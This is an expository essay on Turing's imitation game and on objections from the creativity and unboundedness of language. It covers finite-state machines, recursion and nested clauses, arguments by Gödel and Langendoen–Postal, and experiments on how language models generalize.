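# Turing's claim that a machine can simulate human intelligence, and the objections from creativity and the open-endedness of language

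## What Turing claimed in 1950 and what he meant by a machine

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who worked out the theory of the programmable computer about a decade before anyone built one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, Turing (1950) argued that a digital computer could in principle converse by typed messages so well that a questioner would often mistake it for a person. The article became a founding text of artificial intelligence, but it also faced objections older than computers. In the seventeenth century René Descartes held that no machine could use words as people do. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed could originate nothing. The linguist Noam Chomsky later treated the creativity of ordinary speech as a central fact about the human mind. Critics of today's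 chatbots still draw on all three.

How far these objections reach depends on what exactly Turing claimed. He claimed several things, and they do not stand equally firm.

### The imitation game

Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game. He remarked that trying to answer the question by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to running an opinion poll. The game is played by a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks them typed questions to find out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Asked about the length of his hair, he might answer that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help, but typing that she is the real woman does little good, since the man can type the same.

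Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's part in the game as when a man and a woman played. This replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Later in the article, the machine competes against a man instead of a woman. This is roughly the version now known as the Turing test, in which a questioner must tell a hidden computer from a hidden person. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) counts four pairings in the article (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and concludes that Turing was varying the conditions of a thought experiment, as physicists do, and not specifying a laboratory protocol. This would explain why he did not say how many interrogators a fair trial needs, but it fits less easily with the numerical score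 he went on to predict.

The game tests simulation, which here means producing the same outward behaviour as another system, whatever goes on inside. It excludes voice, skin and hands but allows questions on any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, finds a mate in one at chess after fifteen seconds, and takes half a minute to add 34957 to 70764, answering 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he says later in the article that a machine playing the game well would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

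The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of the article, points out that Turing offered the game only as a "criterion" of thinking, though many writers have taken it for a definition. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the game because it differed too much from a person. Losing would therefore show very little about whether a machine thinks, though winning would be evidence that it does.

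### Machines that a table can describe

Turing wanted to allow machines whose builders could not explain how they worked, but to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He eventually admitted only digital computers. He developed the idea from the human computer, which in 1950 still meant a clerk who calculated by fixed rules, using a rule book and a supply of paper. In the electronic version, a store replaces the paper and the book, an executive unit performs the single operations, and a control ensures that the instructions are carried out in the right order. A typical instruction might be the number 6809430217. The final 17 stands for addition, and the other digits mean that the number in position 6809 is to be added to the one in position 4302 and the result left in 4302. Other instructions are conditional. For example, the machine may jump to another part of the programme if a certain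 position holds a zero, and otherwise continue in sequence. Such instructions let a short programme repeat the same steps until some condition is met.

Digital computers belong to a wider class that Turing called discrete-state machines. Such a machine moves in steps between distinct states, so a table can describe it completely. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still. The wheel has three positions, q1, q2 and q3, and a lamp lights in one of them.

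| | Wheel now at q1 | Wheel now at q2 | Wheel now at q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, lever free | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next position, lever holding | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

The table includes everything that matters to the wheel's behaviour, so anyone who knows the wheel's position and what the lever will do can work out its whole future. Turing compared this with the astronomer Laplace's idea of predicting the universe from its exact present state, but thought prediction was much more practicable for his machines. In the physical world tiny errors grow. The displacement of one electron might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. This does not happen in a discrete-state machine because its states are too far apart. Turing admitted that strictly speaking no such machines exist, since everything moves continuously. Even a light switch passes through positions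 between on and off, though people can ignore them for most purposes.

The wheel has three states. The computer then running at Manchester, where Turing worked, had by his estimate about 2^165,000 states, because its store could hold a vast number of combinations of symbols. He measured a machine's storage capacity by the base-two logarithm of its number of states, which in modern terms is its memory in bits. That gives about 1.6 bits for the wheel and 165,000 for the Manchester machine.

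### One machine that mimics the rest

Turing worked out what he meant by a machine in his mid-twenties, while studying whether a mechanical method exists for deciding which formulas a logical system can prove. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed that no such method exists, which required him to define "mechanical". He imagined a device with a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares, of which it reads one at a time. The present condition and the symbol on the present square together determine what the device prints or erases, whether it moves a square to the left or right, and which condition comes next. For example, three rules are enough to make it print 0 and 1 alternately for ever. If the square is blank, the device prints 0. If it reads a 0, it moves two squares right and prints 1. If it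 reads a 1, it moves two squares right and prints 0.

A table of this kind can itself be written on a tape. Turing numbered the conditions and symbols and wrote out each line of the table in a fixed code, so that a single string described the whole machine. A longer version of the alternating machine, with four conditions, becomes a 47-digit number that begins 3133253117. He then specified one further machine, the universal machine. When such a string is at the start of its tape, the universal machine looks up the line that applies at each step and carries it out, and so prints the same sequence as the machine described.

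The article of 1950 carries the idea over to discrete-state machines in general, in four steps:

1. A table describes any discrete-state machine that has a finite number of states.
2. Given the table, the present state and the inputs, one can calculate what the machine will do next.
3. The calculation follows fixed rules, so a digital computer can perform it.
4. A computer with enough storage and speed can therefore give the answers the other machine would give, and an interrogator typing questions to both could not tell them apart.

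A digital computer with enough storage needs a new programme for each machine it mimics, but no new engineering. The storage requirement is serious. In a June 1951 letter, which Gonçalves prints, Turing told the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that the obvious way of making one finite machine imitate another requires the imitator's size to grow exponentially with the size of the machine it imitates. He thought her methods might reduce this to a constant factor.

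### A theorem, a conjecture and a forecast

Discussions of Turing often run together three claims that need different kinds of support.

Universality is a mathematical result that Turing proved in 1936 for idealised machines with as much tape as they need. Real computers share it up to the limits of their memory. It is easy to confuse with the Church–Turing thesis, which is a separate principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives a common formulation, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, roughly every calculation a clerk could do by explicit rules. It also reports that recent writing in the philosophy of mind often gets the thesis wrong. Neither universality nor the thesis settles whether talking to someone is a calculation of that sort.

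Turing conjectured that some imaginable digital computer would do well in the game. Because digital computers are universal, he could restate this as the question of whether a single computer, given more storage, more speed and a suitable programme, could play the part. With no limit on storage or speed, the conjecture is almost trivially true. A conversation of fixed length allows only a finite number of exchanges, and in 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of the computing field, observed that a machine could in principle look up a ready-made reply to every one of them in a giant dictionary. No physical computer could hold that dictionary, so the conjecture is interesting only if it means that a programme of manageable size, running at a reasonable speed, would be enough. Turing seems to have agreed. When the mathematician Max Newman raised the matter of running time, Turing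 replied that it was the one question involving "all the real technical difficulty".

The forecast is the most open to refutation of the three. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers with about 10^9 bits of storage so that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. That much storage is about 125 megabytes, half of what Turing reckoned the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to hold. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

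Programs in 2000 were not close to fulfilling Turing's prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, entrants to the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest modelled on the game, gave themselves away under fairly unsubtle questioning. Language models did pass the 30 per cent mark in the 2020s, more than twenty years late and with far more storage than Turing allowed. But the five minutes and the 70 per cent are part of the prediction, and changing them would not change the test. The missed date suggests that Turing misjudged how hard the programming would be, but it is not evidence against his conjecture.

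### What universality leaves out

A computer that can mimic any discrete-state machine can mimic a person only if further premises hold. Turing set them out in a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he argued that if the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. This requires that the brain's behaviour be predictable by calculation, at least in principle. The physicist Arthur Eddington had denied that it was, because he held that quantum mechanics makes some events unpredictable even in theory. The computer also needs enough speed, which Turing thought existing machines might already have, and enough storage, which he put at a hundred or more times that of the Manchester machine. Finally, somebody has to work out the programme. Turing compared the problem to that of a man on a desert island who wants to write a treatise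 on family life on Mars, but has no paper and would not know what to write if he had it.

The premise about prediction is the most important philosophically, and it has an obvious difficulty. Turing acknowledged that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, because a small difference in one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. He replied that the game does not require exact prediction. If a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, were asked for the value of pi, a digital computer could not predict its exact answer. But the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and the interrogator would have great trouble telling the two machines apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry expresses doubt that this is enough, and the doubt seems fair, since one well-behaved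 instrument cannot represent every continuous system. Turing gave a somewhat stronger version of the argument in another letter to Worsley, from 1951. He said that if neurons follow laws of chance that we can write down, a large enough computer can calculate random samples of what a whole network of them would do, though this might take more storage than we shall ever have.

The imitation game requires human conversation, which a machine could produce by means quite unlike ours. An argument that brains are not computers therefore does not refute Turing's conjecture. To refute it, a critic has to find something in people's typed conversation that no programme could produce. The objections from language and invention matter so much because they try to do this.

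### Educating a child machine

Turing thought that writing the programme by hand was impractical. He produced about a thousand digits of programme a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the roughly 10^9 digits needed, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He looked for a quicker method in how an adult mind develops, from its initial state at birth through education and other experience. He proposed programming a child's mind and then teaching it, and he hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

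Turing did not expect anyone to build a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This process would resemble evolution but go faster, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can guess at a cure. Teaching would work partly through rewards and punishments, which Turing defined without assuming any feelings. A punishment signal makes whatever the machine did just before less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes it more likely. These signals alone carry very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be punished many times before getting it right. So the teacher also needs an "unemotional" channel, a language for giving the machine orders and facts.

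He also recommended a random element. For example, to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, one can work upwards from 51 or pick numbers at random until one fits, as 81 does. Random picking may try the same number twice, but it needs no record of past attempts and cannot get stuck in a long stretch without solutions. Turing saw learning as a similar search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, with many acceptable solutions.

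Turing argued that a machine with fixed rules of operation can still learn, because learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which bears on Lovelace's objection that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do. He had taught a few things to one small child machine himself, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

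Turing acknowledged that none of this shows the plan would work. He wrote that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and that if he had, he would not have taken such pains over his opponents' errors. Nearly half of the article replies to nine objections, and even if every reply succeeds, the conjecture remains open. In its favor he offers a few analogies, which he called "recitations tending to produce belief". In one, a new idea dies out in a dull mind but sets off more ideas in a fertile one, much as the disturbance from a neutron entering an atomic pile either dies out or grows into an explosion. He said real support would have to come from running the experiment at the end of the century. His friend Robin Gandy, who heard him read passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, described the article as more propaganda than philosophy. That goes a little far,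 since Turing carefully marked his conjectures as conjectures, but the article does answer opponents more than it argues for its own claim.

### From chess to conversation

Turing used other examples before conversation. His machines of 1936 printed digits, and from 1946 his favourite example of machine intelligence was chess. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he compared possible fields and judged learning languages the most impressive because it was "the most human of these activities". He set it aside because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and moving about, and he described an imitation test based on chess.

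Gonçalves traces the change to three opponents, all Fellows of the Royal Society. The physicist Douglas Hartree had objected to the phrase "electronic brain" since 1946, and in 1949 he quoted Lovelace in support. That June, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture in which he refused to equate machine and brain until a machine could write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. He also said that speech separates people from animals, and cited Descartes on the parrot that repeats only what it has been taught. Turing marked that passage in his copy, probably around Christmas. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had dismissed chess at a seminar in Manchester that October. He argued that a machine could play chess because its rules can be written down, and that the same was true of any art to the extent that its rules can be specified. Nobody can write down the rules of good conversation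 in that way.

On this account, Turing deliberately chose to argue on his opponents' terms. The evidence is circumstantial, since he doesn't say so in any known letter, and his 1948 remark about languages shows that he already had the idea. But the order of events supports the account, as does the article itself, in which he quotes Jefferson at length and replies to each of the three.

### The machines that now converse

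Today's programs that carry on such conversations are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, a computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After this first training, companies usually train the model further to converse, often with rewards for good replies, and this stage most resembles Turing's classroom. The context window is the limited stretch of text the model can use at one time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, and some recent models can take in a million or more. Text outside the window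 affects the next word only if it influenced the numbers during training. A language model is a discrete-state machine with a random element. Once training stops, the text in the window corresponds to the wheel's position. With a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, GPT-3 had around 10^9,600 possible full windows, a finite number well below Turing's figure for the states of the Manchester machine.

Turing made a list of things people told him a machine would never do. Alongside falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream, Turing included using words properly, having "as much diversity of behaviour as a man" and doing "something really new". He thought that most such claims rested on experience of small, single-purpose machines, and that the complaint about diversity was really a complaint about storage. Critics who start from language and invention have more exact versions, and they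 name these features as the ones that resist simulation:

- Speech is unbounded. People can make and understand sentences without any upper limit on length, though they have a finite vocabulary and a finite brain.
- What people say suits the situation without the situation dictating it, so that they can give a sensible reply to whatever anyone says to them.
- Words switch meaning from one use to the next, and sometimes take on a sense they have never had before.
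- Conduct and speech are open-ended: cases keep turning up that no rules fixed in advance cover, and people stretch or change the rules to meet them.
- People originate things, where a machine, on Lovelace's view, only carries out what somebody knew how to order.

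## Unlimited sentences from limited means

Unboundedness, the first feature on that list, is easy to turn into an argument against Turing. The argument is that a machine described by a finite table can do only a finite number of things, so if people can produce an unlimited number of sentences, no such machine can talk as they do.

A table with four lines is enough for a finite machine to produce an unlimited number of sentences. Finite machines do have trouble with some kinds of sentence because their memory is limited, but people have the same trouble for the same reason. More ambitious critics have therefore looked for some way in which human thought or language goes beyond what any possible machine can do.

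### What Humboldt meant

People who make this point usually quote Wilhelm von Humboldt (1767–1835), the Prussian statesman and linguist, who wrote that language makes infinite use of finite means. The phrase comes from the introduction to his study of the Kavi language of Java, published posthumously in 1836. An article on Chomsky in the magazine Against the Current (2019) quotes the surrounding passage, where Humboldt says that language confronts a "truly boundless domain", everything that can be thought, and can express all of it because a single power produces both language and thought.

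The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm von Humboldt* explains that he regarded language as an activity, real only while someone is speaking, and compared grammars and dictionaries to a "dead skeleton". He also thought that language helps to form new concepts as well as label existing ones. Trabant and McElvenny (2022), in *Wilhelm von Humboldt*, explain that he therefore saw describing a language's structure as only a first step, and thought a linguist had to study speech and literature to grasp the language itself. On this reading, the infinity lies in what speakers do with their limited means, and no list of possible sentences would capture it.

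Chomsky read Humboldt's phrase more narrowly. In a 1965 passage reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Infinite Uses → Finite Means* (2013), he wrote that people had long understood that language was in some sense creative, but had lacked the technical means to describe a system of recursive processes. A recursive rule is one that can apply to its own results. The means came from work on the foundations of mathematics over the previous thirty years. *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024) identifies this work as the theory of computability, which Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post developed and which showed how a finite system can generate unlimited output. Chomsky, who did most to make Humboldt's phrase famous, thus explained it with mathematics that Turing helped develop. His doubts about machines concern how speakers use their sentences and fit what they say to the occasion.

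### A grammar on an index card

Consider a language with two names, Ann and Bob, two verbs, *sleeps* and *sings*, and the phrase *thinks that*. It has two rules:

1. A name followed by a verb is a sentence.
2. A name followed by *thinks that* and any sentence is a sentence.

The first rule gives four sentences, such as "Bob sings". The second rule embeds any sentence in a longer one, such as "Ann thinks that Bob sings", and can be applied again to the result, giving "Bob thinks that Ann thinks that Bob sings". Each use of the second rule offers a choice of two names, which doubles the number of possibilities, so there are 4 × 2^n sentences with exactly n embeddings.

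| Embeddings (n) | Words in the sentence | Sentences with exactly n | Sentences with up to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
| 10 | 32 | 4,096 | 8,188 |
| 30 | 92 | 4,294,967,296 | 8,589,934,588 |

With up to thirty embeddings, there are more sentences than people alive. The number of embeddings has no limit, because putting "Ann thinks that" in front of any sentence makes a longer one.

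A discrete-state machine can check these sentences, and it needs only four working states. It refuses the sentence wherever the table has a dash.

| State | Next word is a name | *sleeps* or *sings* | *thinks* | *that* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to Named | – | – | – |
| Named | – | go to Finished | go to Thinking | – |
| Thinking | – | – | – | go to Start |
| Finished | – | – | – | – |

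If the machine chooses at random among the permitted words and prints them, the same table produces sentences instead of checking them. The loop from Thinking back to Start lets a finite table cover an infinite set, much as Turing's three rules of 1936 print 0 and 1 for ever. Luuk and Luuk (2012), in *Natural language*, argue that this kind of repetition is enough to account for human performance in language and arithmetic, and that the mind may not need recursion.

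The argument against machines therefore depends on the mistaken assumption that a finite mechanism can produce only a limited range of sentences. If that were true, a finite brain could not produce an unlimited range either.

### Where finite machines do fail

The machine above never has to look back. It can forget how many times Ann and Bob have been thinking, because nothing later in the sentence depends on it. English also lets speakers put one clause in the middle of another:

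- The dog barked.
- The dog the cat chased barked.
- The dog the cat the rat bit chased barked.

The last of these is hard to follow but grammatical. It means that the rat bit the cat, the cat chased the dog, and the dog barked. Each noun needs its own verb later in the sentence, so a sentence that opens with k nouns must end with k verbs.

No machine with a fixed number of states can get this right at every depth. If a machine with m states is run separately on one noun, two nouns, and so on up to m + 1 nouns, there are more runs than states, so two of the runs, say those with i nouns and j nouns, must end in the same state. From there the machine behaves the same way in both cases, so if it correctly accepts i verbs after i nouns, it will also accept i verbs after j nouns, which is not a sentence. A machine with three states must make a mistake on some string with at most four nouns.

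Adding states lets the machine handle deeper nesting before it fails. If it only had to count nouns, b bits of memory could distinguish 2^b depths. But speakers must also remember which nouns were plural. In "The keys the man the dogs chase holds are rusty", the verbs must agree with the nouns in reverse order. With d nouns there are 2^d patterns of singular and plural, each calling for different verbs, so the machine needs at least 2^d states, or one more bit of memory for every extra level of nesting. The natural design is a small fixed control with memory that can grow. A stack, which returns the most recent item first, is enough for this task.

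*Syntax Evolution* (Casares, 2015) sets out the standard ranking of grammars by the machines they require. Regular languages, such as the one about Ann and Bob, need only a finite number of states. Context-free languages, which allow unlimited nesting, need a stack. Human languages seem to lie slightly above these but well below the level that would require the full power of a Turing machine, so a digital computer should be able to handle their syntax.

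A computer can still run out of storage. Turing attributed machines' lack of variety to their small stores, and noted that not long before 1950 few of them could hold even a thousand digits. He saw no theoretical difficulty in a computer with an unlimited store, since it would use only a finite part at any one time and engineers could add more as needed. The proof about nesting supports him, because the machine with m states fails for lack of storage, and a large enough store would let it handle any given depth of nesting.

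People also fail after a few levels of nesting. Most readers lose track of the sentence about the dog, the cat and the rat, which has only three nouns. The linguist Fred Karlsson searched texts in seven European languages and reported in 2007 that this kind of nesting never went deeper than three levels in writing or two in speech. A machine with a modest number of states could handle all the nesting he found.

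### What speakers know and what they can hold

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition reply that such counts measure the wrong thing. They separate competence, the system of knowledge in a speaker's mind, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Someone who has learned long multiplication knows how to multiply two 100-digit numbers and could do it with paper and patience, although nobody can easily do it in their head. Similarly, a reader with a pencil can work through the nested sentence, or one with ten levels, and see that it is correct. Carchidi writes that generative linguists made competence their subject because they thought a full account of use was beyond science.

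The distinction is sensible, but it gives people no advantage over computers. The rules of a program that uses a stack cover every depth of nesting, and the computer's memory limits how deep the program can go. Anyone who ignores memory limits when judging people should also ignore them when judging the program. Casares makes a related point about Turing's original model, which describes a person with a finite internal memory who can use as much external memory as the work needs. People are as powerful as any Turing machine, but only with that external memory.

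A deeper problem, as the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz have argued, is that nobody has shown that human languages are infinite. Langendoen (2010), in *Just how big are natural languages?*, reviews their case and largely accepts it. The usual proof relies on something like the rule about Ann, that putting "Ann thinks that" in front of any English sentence gives another English sentence. If this holds without exception, English is infinite. But claiming that it holds without exception, even for strings a million words long, assumes what the proof is meant to establish. Evidence can't settle the question, because speakers have judged only a finite number of fairly short sentences. A grammarian's model may be infinite because its author gave it a recursive rule, but it doesn't follow that the language is infinite.

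*Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) identifies circular reasoning in some of this literature. Linguists sometimes argue that languages are infinite because the human language faculty is recursive, and sometimes that grammars must be recursive because languages are infinite. The paper concludes that treating languages as infinite is a choice linguists make when building a model.

Langendoen tries to settle the question by asking which expressions speakers need. He says a large finite set would be enough for everyone, since everyone has finite time. Without limits on time and memory, the answer may vary from one community to another. He imagines a people who need only k simple statements and the words for *not*, *and* and *or*. The k statements can be true or false in 2^k combinations, and each distinct claim amounts to a choice of which combinations to allow, so there are 2^(2^k) distinct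 claims. When k = 5, that is 4,294,967,296. A finite language can therefore be far too large for anyone to use all of it. He leaves open whether real languages are finite or infinite.

The critics' objection depends on people commanding infinitely many sentences. Turing's conjecture does not depend on this, since a small set of rules can generate either an infinite number of sentences or a merely enormous one.

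### Minds that keep growing

In 1936 Turing modelled a clerk who calculates by fixed rules. He argued that the clerk has only a finite number of states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the clerk would confuse them. The logician Kurt Gödel objected in a 1972 note headed "A philosophical error in Turing's work" that the mind is not static. People understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they keep learning new ones. The number of states may be finite at every stage, but it might grow towards infinity. Hodges (1998) notes in *Turing's philosophical error?* that Gödel praised Turing's analysis but spent much of his career looking for gaps in it.

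Gödel's suggestion is more careful than the argument from sentences. He granted that the mind is finite at any moment, but thought its advantage over a machine lay in its ability to keep developing. He had in mind the way set theorists keep adopting stronger axioms about infinite sets, and he admitted that nobody understood this well enough to call it a definite procedure.

Growth alone does not take a mind beyond what a machine can do. A Turing machine has a fixed table, but its total condition includes everything on its tape, and the number of possible tapes also grows without limit. Turing had already made a similar point in 1936, when he wrote that a clerk can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more symbols on the paper. To get past machines, Gödel would need growth that no programme could reproduce, and he offers no evidence that human understanding grows in that way. It is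 also unclear whose mind is supposed to converge. Any one mathematician dies after finitely many stages, and every community of mathematicians so far has gone through only finitely many. "Towards infinity" describes an idealised mind that goes on for ever, which no interrogator in Turing's game will meet. Gödel might fairly answer that he was discussing what mental procedures can do in principle, but then his note does not bear on conversation.

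Gödel had made a more sweeping claim earlier in his career. After describing Church and Turing's proof that no mechanical method decides every question in elementary logic, he concluded that a machine would never be able to replace the human mind. The historian of logic Wilfried Sieg, who quotes the claim, attributes it to a "penchant for overly dramatic formulations". The conclusion follows only if people can decide all those questions, which nobody has proved. Turing made the same complaint in 1950 about the use of such theorems. He wrote that a person may be able to catch out a particular machine, but nobody can triumph over all machines at once, and there might always be a cleverer one.

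### More sentences than a grammar can list

In *The Vastness of Natural Languages* (1984), D. Terence Langendoen and Paul Postal claimed that a natural language has more sentences than any grammar could list, even given unlimited time. Their claim depends on allowing sentences of infinite length. The rules about Ann and Bob produce only finite sentences, so they will eventually reach any sentence of their language.

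They started from an infinite stock of ordinary sentences and added a closure principle. As Langendoen restates it, if p1, p2 and so on are in the stock, then their conjunction, "p1 and p2 and …", belongs to the language, even if the list has no last member. If a sentence's level is the number of times "Ann thinks that" comes before "Bob sleeps" or "Bob sings", then each level has two sentences. Choosing one sentence from every level, starting at level one, and joining the choices with *and* gives an infinite sentence. No list can contain every infinite sentence made this way. Given any list, we can build a new sentence by choosing, at level one, the option missing from the first sentence on the list, at level two the option missing from the second, and so on. The new sentence differs from every sentence on the list. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which also shows that the real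 numbers cannot be listed.

The mathematics is right, so the argument depends entirely on the closure principle. Langendoen and Postal defended the principle by arguing that the simplest grammatical account of *and* sets no limit on how many sentences it can join, so any account that sets one is worse. But every sentence can be finite even if the rule sets no maximum, just as every whole number is finite even though there is no largest one.

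Langendoen acknowledges that the argument convinced few linguists. He thinks one reason is that nobody has found a convincing need for infinite sentences. The best candidate is mutual belief, where I know something, you know that I know it, I know that you know that I know it, and so on. But people express this in a short, finite sentence using "and so on." In their book, he and Postal had extended the argument to languages too large to form a set, though by 2010 he had given up that extension because he saw no need for such sentences. No person has ever produced an infinite sentence, so failing to produce one can't disqualify a machine without also disqualifying every speaker of English.

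### More tasks than a programme can cover

A more recent argument replaces sentences with practical tasks. Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, asks whether a robot with a human-like body and a Turing machine for a brain could do everything a person could do, in any surroundings where a person could work. The proposed proof runs as follows:

1. A finite string of whole numbers can describe any object, so the possible objects can be listed one after another.
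2. An environment is a collection of objects. The collections that can be formed from an infinite list cannot themselves be listed.
3. Each environment has its own tasks, so doing all of them for ever requires a different infinite sequence of actions in each.
4. Turing machines can generate only as many infinite sequences as there are programmes, and programmes can be listed.
5. So there are environments in which the robot will fail and a person would not.

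The second step fails for any place where a person could work. Cantor's result about collections applies only if infinite collections are included. Finite collections of objects can be listed by starting with those that have the shortest descriptions and moving on to longer ones. Muraleedharan's own definition limits an environment to a finite number of objects in a box-shaped region. Measuring the objects' positions to infinitely many decimal places would not save the step, because no person could tell such environments apart by sight or touch.

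The fourth step has a separate flaw. It counts the sequences that machines can produce without input, but the robot has sensors. A very simple machine that copies its input can produce any sequence that someone feeds it. A robot that looks around the room before acting doesn't need a separate programme for each room, and neither does a person.

The comparison is also unfair about time, because the robot has to carry out all the possible tasks over an infinite period, while a person who lives eighty years does a finite number of things in a finite number of places. The argument doesn't show that people could complete the infinite version, and if their brains are finite and work by rules, the same counting argument would apply to them. Muraleedharan avoids this by proposing that quantum events in the brain supply sequences that no Turing machine can compute. But those sequences are random,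 and Turing allowed for digital computers with a random element. He added that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has one, since a machine that bases its choices on the digits of pi looks much the same.

The paper also makes an argument about memory. A Turing machine has an infinite tape by definition, but it could never establish this by inspecting the tape, whereas the mathematician who defined the machine knows it at once. That is true, but the mathematician knows it because of the definition, and has no better way to find out how much their own brain can hold than the machine has to find out the length of its tape.

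### A finite window and a growing notebook

A language model whose window has a fixed size is a finite machine, so the proof about nesting applies to it. If two sentence openings differ only in words that fall outside the window, the model must treat them alike. A clause such as "the cat chased" takes about three tokens, so GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens has space for more than six hundred levels, compared with the three that Karlsson found in human writing. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses that space reliably.

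Two ordinary techniques loosen the limit. In the first, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is too little for a hard question if it must answer immediately. Writing out steps gives it more computation, and it can read them back from the window, as a clerk would from paper. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind current language models. They showed that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial of the question's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Without written steps, it can solve only a much smaller class of problems.

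The second technique is to give the model storage outside the window, such as files it can read and change. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that this can be enough for universality. He connected an existing Google language model to an external memory, without retraining it, and used a fixed set of prompts to make it carry out the instructions of a universal Turing machine with fifteen states and two symbols. The model serves as the control and the memory as the tape, as in Turing's 1936 design, but with a neural network in place of the table. The combination is universal as long as the model never makes a mistake on those prompts and the memory can keep growing.

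The unlimited number of possible sentences is therefore no objection in principle to language models. A practical question remains about whether networks that learn from examples acquire rules they can apply to new and longer cases, or only patterns that work on cases like those in training.

### Tests on machines

For several years, neural networks seemed unable to reliably combine familiar words in new ways. *Generalization without Systematicity*, published by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in 2018, tested the recurrent networks then common in translation software. The networks had to translate 20,910 commands in a small made-up language into sequences of actions, so that "jump twice" became JUMP JUMP. When they trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network translated 99.8 per cent of the rest correctly. In a second test, the networks saw "jump" only on its own during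 training, along with many commands for walking, running and looking. A child who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the networks got only about 1 per cent of such commands right. In a third test, they trained on commands that needed at most 22 actions and then had to translate commands that needed up to 48. The best score was about 21 per cent. The networks could handle new commands similar to their training examples, but they had not learned rules that also worked for longer sequences.

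Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Nature* in 2023. They taught 25 people a language of nonsense words, some of which stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. After 14 examples, the volunteers applied the hidden rules correctly in about 81 per cent of new cases. The researchers then trained a small transformer on many such languages, each with different rules, so that it had to work out every new language from a handful of examples. It did about as well as the people and made similar mistakes, while GPT-4 gave the right answer at most 58 per cent of the time. The small network also solved the "jump" test almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to recombine familiar parts. However, it failed completely on commands longer than those in its training, and length is the part of the problem that matters for producing unlimited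 sentences.

Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already overcome that obstacle in 2022 with a larger model. They prompted a descendant of GPT-3 to break each long command into shorter ones, translate these, and build the full answer from the results. With 14 worked examples, it got at least 99 per cent of the commands right, including the long ones. When the same model reasoned step by step without breaking the command up, it got 16 per cent right. The commands had been public for years, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but if it had memorised the answers, the method of prompting should not have mattered so much.

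Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2021 that transformers did worse than chance at making verbs agree with nouns across a nested clause. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people in the comparison had received instructions and practice, while the models had received none. Given a short prompt with a few examples, large models outperformed the human volunteers and still did well on sentences nested more deeply than those in the human study. The earlier comparison may therefore have measured the models' unfamiliarity with the task rather than their competence.

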